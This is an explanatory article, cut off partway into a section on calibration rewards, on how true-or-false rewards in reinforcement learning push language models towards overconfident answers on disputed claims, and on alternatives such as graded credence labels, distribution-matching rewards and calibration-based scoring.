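# Graded confidence labels and a disputed category as alternatives to true-or-false rewards in AI training

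## How true-or-false rewards treat unsettled questions

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its output and adjusting the model to make high-scoring output more likely. Developers apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after pretraining, a long first stage in which the model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The claims a model ends up making depend a good deal on where the scores come from.

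For many tasks, true-or-false rewards come from an answer key. A developer collects questions and stores a reference answer with each one, such as "408" for a sum or "Canberra" for a question about capitals. The model writes an answer, and a verifier checks it against the reference answer. The verifier is usually a short program and sometimes a second model; for code, it may be a fixed test that the code has to pass. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

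Plenty of what people ask a chatbot has no stored answer. Nobody keeps a key to which of two condolence letters is kinder. For such questions developers use a preference judge: a person, or a model trained on people's choices, that picks the better of several answers without a reference answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out how the trained version, called a reward model, comes about. People compare responses to the same prompt, choosing one and rejecting another. The reward model then learns to give every response a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which response people chose:

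$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1)+\exp(r_2)}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. A response that scores one point higher than the other should win about 73% of comparisons. In training, the reward model's score replaces the verifier's 1 or 0. It measures what people tend to like, which may differ from what is accurate. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that problems with overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models.

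### From a verdict to an update

A score on a single answer is hard to use alone. A 1 means little on a question the model always gets right and a lot on one it nearly always misses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, deals with this by comparing a model's answers with one another. The model produces several answers to the same question, the verifier scores each, and a formula turns each score into an "advantage". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it as

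$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. In words: reward minus group mean, divided by group standard deviation. A positive advantage means that an answer scored above its group's average, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, and a negative one that it scored below. The update then makes the words of above-average answers more probable and the words of below-average answers less so. A cap limits how far a single update can move things, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier copy of the model.

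GRPO in its usual form gives every word of an answer the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes in passing. So when an answer loses, training penalizes its accurate sentences along with the rest.

The other detail is the division by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1 or 0, everything depends on q, the share of the group that earned a 1, which is how *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) treats it. A little algebra gives each matching answer an advantage of √((1−q)/q) and each non-matching answer −√(q/(1−q)). Take eight answers, six of which match. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each match gets +0.58 and each miss gets −1.73. The rarer outcome moves the model more, answer for answer. If all eight match, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question has no further pull on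 the model. (The standard deviation is then zero as well, so implementations put a small floor under it to avoid dividing by zero.)

### Three claims and one answer key

True-or-false rewards work well for the claim "smoking causes lung cancer". The evidence is settled and the reference answer "true" is correct, so training a model to assert the claim moves the model towards accuracy.

"A moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment" is still a claim about facts. Better evidence could in principle settle it, but at present the evidence is disputed. "The minimum wage should be raised" also depends on values. Two people could agree on every employment figure and still disagree about it because they weigh higher pay against lost jobs differently. Any reference answer to it would be a political position. The smoking claim, the employment claim and the policy claim will serve as running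 examples.

The trouble with the employment claim shows up in a small calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a developer gathers sources on it, finds that 60% support it and 40% do not, and stores the reference answer "true". The model might reply in any of three ways:

- "Yes, it reduces employment." The verifier finds a match: 1.
- "No, it does not." No match: 0.
- "The evidence leans towards a reduction, but serious studies disagree." This is not equivalent to "true" either: 0.

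The hedged reply is the most accurate of these, but it receives the same reward as the flat denial. Damani and colleagues' general objections to the 1-or-0 reward apply here. It rewards a lucky guess as much as a confident, correct answer and penalises abstaining as much as an error, so it encourages guessing.

Under GRPO, this steadily pushes the model toward asserting the claim. If six of eight replies assert it and two hedge, the advantages worked out above push each hedged reply down three times as hard as they push each assertion up. After enough rounds, nearly every reply asserts the claim, the rewards in the group stop varying, and the pressure disappears, but nothing in the reward brings the hedge back. A more lenient verifier that accepted "probably true" as a match for "true" would only partly help. It would give a reward of 1 to "probably true", "true" and "certainly true" alike,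 which would remove the penalty on hedging without adding any reason to hedge by the right amount.

Asserting the claim every time would still be the model's best policy if the developer, instead of rounding 60% up to "true", drew the label at random from the sources each time the question came up. The label would then be "true" on 60% of occasions and "false" on 40%, matching the split in the literature. Asserting would earn 0.6 on average, denying would earn 0.4, and hedging would still earn nothing. A model that copied the split, asserting 60% of the time and denying 40%, would average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, less than the 0.6 it would earn by always asserting.

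Even with GRPO's normalisation, training on randomly drawn labels is noisier and still tends towards constant assertion. In a group of four assertions and four denials, an assertion gets +1 when the drawn label is "true" and −1 when it is "false", which averages +0.2 if "true" is drawn 60% of the time. Relabelling alone cannot fix this, because only assertions and denials can earn a reward and neither expresses 60%.

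The 60% is the share of sources on one side, not the probability that the claim is true. Ten papers that analyse the same wage rise with the same data provide less evidence than ten independent findings.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A natural next step is to have the model state a probability and to score that. The goal is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. A forecaster is calibrated at 60% if about 60% of the statements they made with that confidence turned out true. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort statements into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more statements. Damani and colleagues found that RLVR worsened calibration on kinds of questions outside its training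 set.

Calibration alone doesn't make predictions very useful. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning, is perfectly calibrated, but their predictions don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Calibration is also a property of many statements taken together, so a training reward needs some way to score statements one at a time.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The standard example is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim is 60% likely to be true. Stating 60% gives a score of 0.4² = 0.16 if the claim proves true and 0.6² = 0.36 if it proves false, so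 the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The table compares this with the expected scores for other stated probabilities, and shows what would happen if the score used the plain gap instead of its square.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The expected Brier score is lowest when the forecaster states their real probability, 60%. The plain gap is lowest at 100%, which makes it an improper rule with the same defect as the 1-or-0 reward. If p is the forecaster's real probability and q is the stated one, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from the forecaster's uncertainty and doesn't depend on q, so the score is lowest when the first term is zero, which happens only when q equals p.

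A rain forecast can be scored because the weather settles it. No such event settles the employment claim, so the stored label has to stand in for the outcome. If that label is always "true", the model scores best by stating 100%, and a proper scoring rule trains the same overclaim as before. If the developer draws the label at random from the sources, the model scores best on average by stating 60%, which is again only the vote share. A proper scoring rule gives a model reason to report honestly how likely the label is to be "true", but the evidence for the claim may not justify that probability.

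### The political lean of reward models trained on facts

If faulty labels on disputed claims can teach a model to take sides, models trained on "truth" might show a political slant. The best-known experiment in this area used models that were small even for its time and is now mainly of historical interest. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit falsehoods; FEVER, built on facts from Wikipedia; SciQ, on science; and 4,000 very plain facts and falsehoods that they generated with other language models. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with openly documented training data, and trained each of the twelve combinations of dataset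 and size five times on different splits of the data.

They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the two statements to be similar in length and style. The left-leaning statements received the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. Three publicly available reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also favored the left-leaning statements.

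The lean varied a good deal by topic. Fulay and colleagues ran a regression with one term for overall political lean (−0.050 for the truth-trained models, where negative means left and positive means right) and another for each topic's departure from it. The topic term was −0.182 for labour unions, +0.201 for the death penalty and +0.081 for taxation. The paper lists climate among the topics with the strongest left lean, but that result comes mostly from the preference-trained models. In the truth-trained models, the terms for climate (−0.016) and the minimum wage (+0.036) were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averages can also hide differences outside politics. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found reward models with near-zero overall stereotype scores because opposite biases on different social categories cancelled out.

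The experiment doesn't show that true-or-false labels introduce political bias into a model. The labels were mostly sound. When Fulay and colleagues inspected several hundred of the generated statements, 90 to 95% were objectively true or false. They had also searched all four datasets for explicitly political content, found about 2% in TruthfulQA and under 1% elsewhere, and removed it before training. Nobody tested how labeling a disputed claim "true" would affect these reward models, or used them to train a chatbot. Many of the test statements also resemble the policy claim more than the employment claim, and it is unclear what a truth score for such a statement means.

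The experiment does cast doubt on a different plan, which is to delete contested questions and train on the rest. Fulay and colleagues did roughly that, and the lean remained. They also checked whether wording could explain it, using a simple model that sees only runs of up to three words. That model reproduced the pattern on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so the source of the lean remained unclear.

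No one appears to have repeated the experiment directly, but later work bears on the explanation. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data from two starting points, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions ranked words of agency such as "freedom" and "success" higher than the Gemma versions did, while the Gemma versions favoured words of communion such as "love" and "family". More preference data narrowed the difference, but offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. If reward models carry over values from pretraining, Pythia's political lean may have come from there too. This is plausible but remains an inference, because Christian and colleagues did not measure left against right.

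Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, interprets the 2024 result differently. He argues that a truthful model follows scientific consensus, which is closer to liberal positions on topics such as climate and public health, but he offers no new test. The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. The truth-trained models showed no extra lean on climate, where his explanation should work best, and leaned furthest left on labour unions, where there is no obvious equivalent of the climate consensus. He also attributes political lean to the training that follows pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with what Christian and colleagues found.

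There is also some doubt about whether reward models generally lean left. Elle compared seven reward models with American opinion surveys and found them closest to people from the South with less formal education, a group not usually thought of as left-leaning. One of the seven, UltraRM, is also one of the three preference-trained models in which Fulay and colleagues found a left lean. Both findings can be true because Elle measured agreement with groups of survey respondents, while Fulay and colleagues measured reward for partisan statements.

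The format of a test can matter as much as its answer key. The forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a re-run of a Washington Post test of chatbots. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-wing arguments in 38.0% of answers under the newspaper's conditions, which included a word limit, and in 16.7% without the limit. These were chatbots and not reward models, but the effect resembles that of the answer key, since a format that leaves little room for a second side leads to more one-sided answers.

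### Four proposed safeguards

Four proposals try to keep the usefulness of an answer key without forcing a verdict on claims like the one about employment.

- A credence label stores a probability with the question in place of "true" or "false", perhaps 0.6 for the employment claim and close to 1 for the smoking claim.
- A disputed label is a third reference value, beside true and false, for claims on which the evidence or the experts conflict, and questions that carry it go to a preference judge instead of a verifier.
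- An agreement threshold keeps a claim from counting as fact until enough sources or judges agree on it.
- An evidence statement describes which way the evidence points, how strong it is and how far experts agree, and the reward goes to answers that convey this accurately.

Each alternative can be judged by whether it is specified well enough to build and whether anyone has tested it on disputed facts. To build it, an engineer would need to know who assigns the label, from which sources, and exactly what the verifier computes. For testing, researchers often use substitutes, such as labels on which annotators disagreed or exam questions that are hard for a model. These are easier to find, but an exam question has a known right answer, unlike the employment claim.

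## Labels that carry a probability

Training on a credence label such as 0.7 takes little more than the squared-gap score from the previous section, but deciding what the number means is harder. It could mean that seven of ten annotators (people who label data) chose "true". It could be the probability that the claim is true, given those ten answers. Or it could be one expert's credence, the degree of belief she would report after reading the literature.

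If ten experts each had a credence of 0.7 in a claim, all ten would tick "true" on a form that offered only "true" and "false", giving a vote share of 1.0. If seven were certain the claim was true and three were certain it was false, the vote share would be 0.7. The average credence is 0.7 in both cases, although nobody in the second group holds a view close to that. A developer who stores only the average credence can't tell whether the experts were all moderately confident or sharply divided.

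### From a vote to a probability

Getting from a vote to a probability takes assumptions about how often annotators are right and whether they err independently. Take ten annotators who work independently and are each right 70% of the time, and a claim that was as likely true as false before anyone looked at it. Each "true" vote multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, and each "false" vote divides them by the same amount. With seven votes against three, four are left over:

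$$\text{odds} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 29.6, \qquad P(\text{true}) = \frac{29.6}{30.6} \approx 0.97$$

A vote share of 0.7 can correspond to a probability of 0.97, because the probability here depends only on the margin. With 70 votes out of 100, the vote share would still be 0.7, but the margin would be 40 and the probability would be practically 1.

The probability changes if annotators copy their answers. If all ten copied one source that is right 70% of the time, their vote would be unanimous, but the probability that it is correct would be only 0.7. If seven copied one source and three copied another, the 7–3 split would amount to one piece of evidence on each side.

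| How the ten annotators worked | Vote share for "true" | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Independently, each right 55% of the time | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Seven copied one source and three another, both right 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| All copied one source, right 70% of the time | 1.0 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the vote share and the probability happen to be nearly equal because of the 55% figure. Nobody knows which row applies to the employment claim. Economists share datasets and methods, so their errors are not independent, and too few claims of this kind have been settled to show how often economists are right about them.

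### Estimating who is reliable

Developers do have a standard way to estimate annotators' accuracy without an answer key. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979, for doctors' conflicting records of the same patients, and many later methods build on it. The procedure goes round in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of every item by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator says "true" on the true items and "false" on the false ones.
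3. Reweigh the votes with these rates, as in the odds calculation above, to get a new probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop moving.

Suppose the loop settles on accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% for three annotators. The first says "true" about an item and the other two say "false". The odds in favor of "true" are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so the model gives "true" a probability of 0.8, even though most annotators said "false". This is better than a majority vote if one annotator is careful and the others are not.

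The loop assumes that every item has a hidden true answer, because an error rate measures how often an annotator departs from that answer. It therefore cannot represent an open question. Suppose ten economists, six from one school of thought and four from another, label a set of claims, half of which are disputed. They all agree on the settled claims and split by school on the disputed ones. The initial majority vote sides with the six, so step 2 estimates that the six are always right and the four are right half the time. An annotator who is right half the time gets no weight, so the model then assigns near certainty to the larger school's answer on every disputed claim. Hiring more economists in the same proportions would not help.

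Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, criticise the assumption of a single true label, which they find even in methods that allow for annotators of varying accuracy. They want researchers to separate disagreement caused by error from plausible variation, which comes from subjectivity or ambiguity. They admit that this is circular, because researchers infer that a task is subjective when people disagree, then decide how much of the disagreement is error by how subjective they think the task is.

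The employment claim doesn't fit either half of the split very well. Economists disagree about it because the evidence is weak, not because some of them made careless mistakes or because the sentence has two legitimate readings. There is one answer, at least once someone specifies the place, the period and the size of the rise.

Gruber and colleagues describe one type of label that is a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. Their example is a Beta(8, 3.5) distribution, which centres on 0.70 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. A label like this could show how weak the evidence is by distinguishing seven votes out of ten from 700 out of 1,000, which a single value of 0.7 can't do. They think it is the least studied type, and note that people are not naturally equipped to give labels in that form.

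### What training on the number does

Here c is the credence label and q is the model's stated probability. If the developer keeps true-or-false labels and draws "true" with probability c each time the question comes up, the expected squared error is (q − c)² + c(1 − c). This is the formula from the previous section, with c in place of the forecaster's probability. If the developer instead stores c itself and scores the model on (q − c)², the c(1 − c) term disappears. That term doesn't depend on q, so the expected error is lowest at q = c with either method.

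The stored label is much less noisy than a drawn one. Suppose c is 0.7 and the model already states 70%. A drawn label produces a penalty of 0.09 or 0.49, and each draw pushes the model's estimate up or down even though it already matches c. The stored 0.7 produces a penalty of zero and leaves the estimate unchanged.

Under GRPO, sampling a "true" or "false" label can bias training as well as add noise, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose c is still 0.7 and a group has two replies, one stating 70% and the other 80%. When the sampled label is "true", the 80% reply has the smaller error (0.04 against 0.09). When it is "false", the 70% reply does (0.49 against 0.64). On average the 70% reply has a slightly smaller error, 0.21 against 0.22, as it should. But in a group of two, GRPO gives the reply with the smaller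 error an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. The 80% reply gets the +1 in 70% of draws, so its average advantage is +0.4, and training moves the model towards overstatement. With the stored label, the 70% reply gets the +1 every time. A developer who uses GRPO therefore has a good reason to store the probability and not sample from it.

This helps only if c is right. If the evidence supports 0.55 and the label is 0.7, the model scores best by stating 70%. Random errors in the labels may partly cancel out over many similar questions, but a consistent bias will not. If a developer's labels are 0.15 too high on every claim that one political side likes, the model will learn that bias.

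### Whether the distribution is the truth

A more radical view of what 0.7 means is that the vote share needs no conversion. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) take this position for ambiguous data in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that when three of five annotators label a picture "cat" and two label it "dog", the 3–2 split is itself the ground truth, and collapsing it to "cat" teaches false confidence.

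Their experiment compared soft labels (the full split) with hard labels (the majority choice). They trained small classifiers on frozen, ready-made representations of text and images, so that only the label type differed, and repeated the best configuration for each label type with ten random seeds. They measured how far the predictions were from the annotators' split using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.

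| Data | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Sentence inference | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' labels on all three datasets without significantly reducing accuracy. The reported average improvement of 32% looks too high, because the three reductions average about 20%. The 32% figure matches the reduction on the photographs alone.

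The experiment shows that a model trained on vote shares learns vote shares. Whether a vote share is the truth depends on the question. There may be nothing more to know about politeness than how people take a remark, but the photographs show actual animals, and a blurry cat is still a cat even if 40% of annotators call it a dog. Singh and colleagues also treat a 60–40 split and a model that is "60% confident" as the same thing, which is the confusion in the table of annotators above. For the employment claim, a 60–40 split among economists would show how economists divide but leave open what happens to employment.

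### Rewarding a match with the annotators

The classifiers above learned by ordinary supervised training. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brought label distributions into reinforcement learning with GRPO. Its main test uses ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 annotations each. Annotators judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence is "A child in a red jacket, waist deep in a pit on the beach" and the second is "A child is building a sandcastle on the beach". Nobody thought the second followed from the first, 77% chose "neutral", and 23% chose "contradiction".

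The model's job is to write down a probability for each of the three labels, adding up to 1. A program reads the numbers and computes the reward:

$$r = w \,\bigl[\,1 - D(\hat p, p)\,\bigr]$$

Here p is the annotators' distribution, p̂ is the model's, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, which is the square root of the average KL divergence of each distribution from their mean. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The weight w is meant to make contested items count for more. It is the entropy of the annotators' distribution, scaled so that it is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly.

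On the sandcastle pair, the trained model answered 10% "follows", 80% "neutral" and 10% "contradiction". Its distance from the annotators' labels is 0.26 and the weight is 0.49, so the reward is 0.49 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.36. Before training, the model answered 5%, 90% and 5%, which would earn almost the same reward.

The contrast is larger on a harder pair, about economists who tired of clever analyses, where annotators split 45% "follows", 17% "neutral" and 38% "contradiction". The untrained model put 100% on "contradiction", at a distance of 0.64. After training it gave 20%, 50% and 30%, which reduced the distance to 0.32 but put half the probability on the label that annotators chose least. On this item, the model had learned to spread probability across the labels but had learned little about where annotators disagreed. Its written explanation also described the probability of contradiction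 as "high" just before assigning it 30%.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in several ways. In the results below, F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model's most probable label matches the annotators' most common one, with the three labels counting equally.

| Training on ChaosNLI | Jensen–Shannon distance (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
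| None | 0.375 | 0.473 |
| Majority-label reward | 0.477 | 0.650 |
| Distribution reward, no entropy weight | 0.192 | 0.686 |
| Distribution reward with entropy weight | 0.181 | 0.758 |

The majority-label reward improved the model's choice of label but moved its probabilities further from the annotators' than before training, as one would expect from the argument about true-or-false keys. The distribution reward improved both the choice of label and the match with the annotators' probabilities. Its gains on F1 came largely from "contradiction", the rarest majority label, where the score was 0.83, compared with 0.50 for the majority-label reward.

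Results on two emotion-recognition datasets were weaker. The distance fell from 0.580 to 0.544 on podcast speech and from 0.542 to 0.465 on Reddit comments, where F1 stayed at about 0.59.

The size of the gap between 0.477 and 0.181 depends partly on the choice of baseline. According to the appendix, the majority-label reward is the probability that the model puts on the majority label. This is the plain-gap rule from the previous section, so the experiment compared a reward for matching the annotators with one that encourages total certainty. A squared-error reward against the same majority labels would have been a more informative comparison, because it would have given the model some reason to hedge when it was unsure which label had won.

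### Does the entropy weight do anything?

Adding the entropy weight seems to raise F1 from 0.686 to 0.758, and Wu and colleagues conclude that contested items are especially instructive. It is hard to see how the weight could produce this. GRPO compares replies to the same question, and every reply to a question carries the same weight. In the advantage formula the weight appears in the numerator and again in the standard deviation underneath:

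$$\frac{w\,r_i - w\,\bar r}{w\,s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the unweighted rewards in the group. The small constant that guards against division by zero keeps the cancellation from being perfect, but with a value of 0.0001 and a typical spread in rewards of 0.05, halving the weight would change the advantages by only about 0.2%. The one place where the weight clearly bites is on unanimous items. There it is zero, all rewards are zero, and the item drops out of training, which is a filter and not a graded emphasis.

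The appendix describes nothing that would stop GRPO's division from cancelling the weight, and the remaining settings are the defaults of TRL, an open-source training library. According to the appendix, every result comes from a single run because the training is expensive. The rise in accuracy from 0.736 to 0.768, about 20 items in a test set of roughly 620, is therefore most likely due to chance variation between runs. On the Reddit comments, the weight made the distance worse, from 0.449 to 0.465. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show whether the gain is due to chance. A developer who wants contested items to count for more could apply the weight after GRPO's division instead of before it.

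### The distance with few annotators

With 100 annotations per item, the observed split is close to what a much larger crowd would give. The choice of score matters when items have far fewer annotations, as they do in most datasets.

Take the extreme case of one annotator per item, and a population that splits 70/30 on items of a certain kind. Each stored label is then 100% one way or the other. A good score would still lead the model to state 70% for such items, and squared error does so on average. The expected Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the quantity before the square root, is lowest when the model states about 82%. The distance, which is what SHALA-LLM uses, is lowest at 100%. Stating 100% gives an expected distance of 0.30, against 0.50 for stating the correct 70%. (The full reward would fail in another way, since a single annotator is always unanimous and the entropy weight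 would be zero throughout.)

With five annotators per item, the problem is smaller but remains, because the expected distance is lowest at 80%. This matters for the emotion datasets, where items have between three and a dozen annotations. It would matter more for disputed factual claims, where a developer might find four or five experts willing to label each one. Squared error between the stated and observed shares avoids the bias in the average score and is no harder to compute.

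### Matching a population without stating a probability

SHALA-LLM needs the model to write its probabilities down. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, reward the frequencies of ordinary answers instead. Their model receives a survey question and a profile of a respondent (age, party, religion and so on) and answers as that person would. An exact-match reward, 1 if the answer equals what the real respondent said, drives the model towards the most common answer. So they add a second reward. For each question and demographic group, the training program keeps a running estimate of how often the model gives each answer, and compares it with how often real people in that group gave it:

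$$\text{reward for answer } k = (\text{human share of } k) - (\text{model's recent share of } k)$$

If 70% of a group agreed with a statement and the model has recently agreed 90% of the time, "agree" gets a reward of −0.2 and "disagree" gets +0.2. Both rewards are zero when the model's shares match the group's. Questions with ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", use a cumulative version of this reward.

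Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on American opinion surveys, using three random seeds, and compared the results with those from the same pipeline without the new reward. For new respondents answering questions used in training, the new reward lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.104 to 0.068, while accuracy on individual answers was about the same (52.4% against 51.6%). On unseen questions, it lowered the divergence from 0.103 to 0.088, with accuracy at 53.1% against 53.5%. These divergences are calculated without the square root and with a different logarithm, so they are not comparable with the ChaosNLI figures.

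The model remained some way from the human distribution, which is partly explained by the exact-match reward still being in the sum with equal weight. For a 70/30 question on which the profiles don't help to tell people apart, the two rewards balance when the model gives the majority answer 90% of the time (ignoring GRPO's rescaling). Supervised training directly on the group distributions got much closer, with a divergence of 0.0075.

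However, a method can score well on that measure without capturing how groups differ. A baseline that ignored the profiles and gave everyone the overall split for the question scored 0.0071. Ma and colleagues also correlated the models' group differences with the real ones, and the correlation was 0.077 for the supervised model and 0.329 for the model with the new reward. A developer who grades a model by its average match to a crowd could easily miss this gap.

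Vote shares are well suited to simulated opinion surveys. If 70% of a group favour a policy, 0.7 is the correct answer, because the simulation is meant to predict that share rather than an underlying true-or-false fact.

### RLVR and the prediction of disagreement

If true-or-false rewards push models towards one answer, models trained that way might be worse at recognising where people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this with hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments, and preferences between chatbot replies. They asked models what proportion of annotators would choose a given label. They compared the DeepSeek-R1 series of reasoning models with models built on the same base but trained with rewards from human preferences, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

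On items where annotators were closely divided, the reasoning models came closer to the true share in only 18% of 50 comparisons. The results were mixed on randomly chosen items, most of which were less contested. In 62% of those comparisons the reasoning models came closer to the true share, and in 40% they better predicted which items would divide people.

When the preference-trained models reasoned step by step, they beat their own immediate answers in 70% of comparisons on the divided items, so thinking before answering was not in itself the cause. Making the R1 models think for longer rarely helped significantly. In a sample of 40 items, Ni and colleagues found that the reasoning models mostly worked through the annotation guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the preference-trained models considered that people have different backgrounds.

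The 18% somewhat overstates the practical gap. Without worked examples in the prompt, the R1 models missed the true share on divided items by 0.22 to 0.26 on average, depending on the dataset. The preference-trained models missed by 0.19 to 0.24 when they reasoned and by 0.22 to 0.29 when they did not. All of these averages are poor, because the divided items were selected to have a minority share between a third and a half, so answering "50%" every time would never miss by more than 0.17.

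The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the smaller R1 models learned by imitating the largest one's output and did not go through RLVR themselves, and the two families differ in other training too. Wu and colleagues' majority-label run is cleaner evidence, though it is only one run on one small model. In that run, the same model matched the annotators less closely after training on a single-answer reward.

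Training on actual vote shares helped a good deal. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-V3, a small, older language model, to predict the share of annotators who would label a post as hate speech. Its predicted disagreement correlated with the real disagreement at 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best of the large models they prompted.

They distinguish this skill from calibration. Suppose 60% of annotators choose a label, and the answer key records that majority label as correct. A model that gives the label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that item by the answer key, but it misses that the other 40% disagreed. A model needs both abilities for the employment claim, since a user might reasonably ask how economists are divided on it and how likely it is to be true.

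### Soft rewards that measure something else

The phrase "soft reward" has a second meaning in this literature that has nothing to do with doubt about the claim. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, train on exam questions with written reference answers. Their verifier is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the end of the model's reply, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for no match. For the soft reward they take the probabilities behind that output:

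$$r = \frac{P(1)}{P(0)+P(1)}$$

A reward of 0.7 means that the verifier assigns a 70% probability that the reply matches the reference answer. If the reference answer is "heart attack", the reply "myocardial infarction" should score close to 1. A reply that gives only part of a reference answer might score near 0.5.

Su and colleagues tested soft rewards on college-level Chinese exam questions with the multiple-choice options removed. With their own 7-billion-parameter verifier, switching from binary to soft rewards under GRPO raised the trained model's accuracy from 25.0% to 30.3%. Across three training algorithms and two verifiers, the gains ranged from 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points.

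The scoring still assumes that the reference answer is correct. If the reference answer for the employment claim is "true", a flat assertion might earn 0.98, a careful reply that the evidence leans that way 0.4, and a denial 0.02 (these numbers are invented). The careful reply earns more than it would under a strict 1-or-0 check, but still far less than the flat assertion. Its score also depends on how the verifier interprets "leans", not on how strong the evidence is. Su and colleagues' questions cover economics, political science and philosophy, so some of the reference answers may well be open to dispute, but their tests measure accuracy as agreement with those answers.

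### Credence labels for disputed facts

None of these experiments trained a model on credence labels for disputed factual claims. Those that trained on graded labels used people's survey answers or annotators' judgments about sentence pairs, emotions, politeness, photographs and hate speech, and each label was the share of people who gave a particular answer. The same reward formula would work for the employment claim, but someone would have to justify assigning it a probability of 0.6.

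Language models could produce such numbers cheaply, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) gives some idea of how far to trust them. Wang and Li asked three current models for probabilities on social-science texts, for example whether a news sentence states a fact or an opinion. They then used either the probabilities or the single most likely label as data in a statistical analysis, not to train a model. The uncorrected probabilities gave more accurate results than the single labels in only five of nine comparisons. After a correction based on a small sample of human labels, they did better in all nine.

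The correction works because human coders define what counts as right in those tasks. A developer could do something similar for disputed claims by asking a panel of economists about a sample of them and adjusting the machine's numbers to match the answers. The adjusted labels would then estimate what the panel believes. If the economists voted, the developer would still need to know how reliable and independent they are to turn the vote shares into probabilities. If they reported credences, the labels would be opinions about how likely each claim is to be true, though no better than the panel's judgment.

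## Rewarding a model for stating how likely it is to be right

A developer who can't justify a probability label for a claim can keep the true-or-false label and ask the model for a probability instead. The model answers, states how confident it is that the answer is right, and earns a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. Much of the later work builds on reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a version of this method that Damani and colleagues proposed.

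### The arithmetic of RLCR

The verifier checks the answer against the key as before. Write z for its verdict (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) and q for the model's stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

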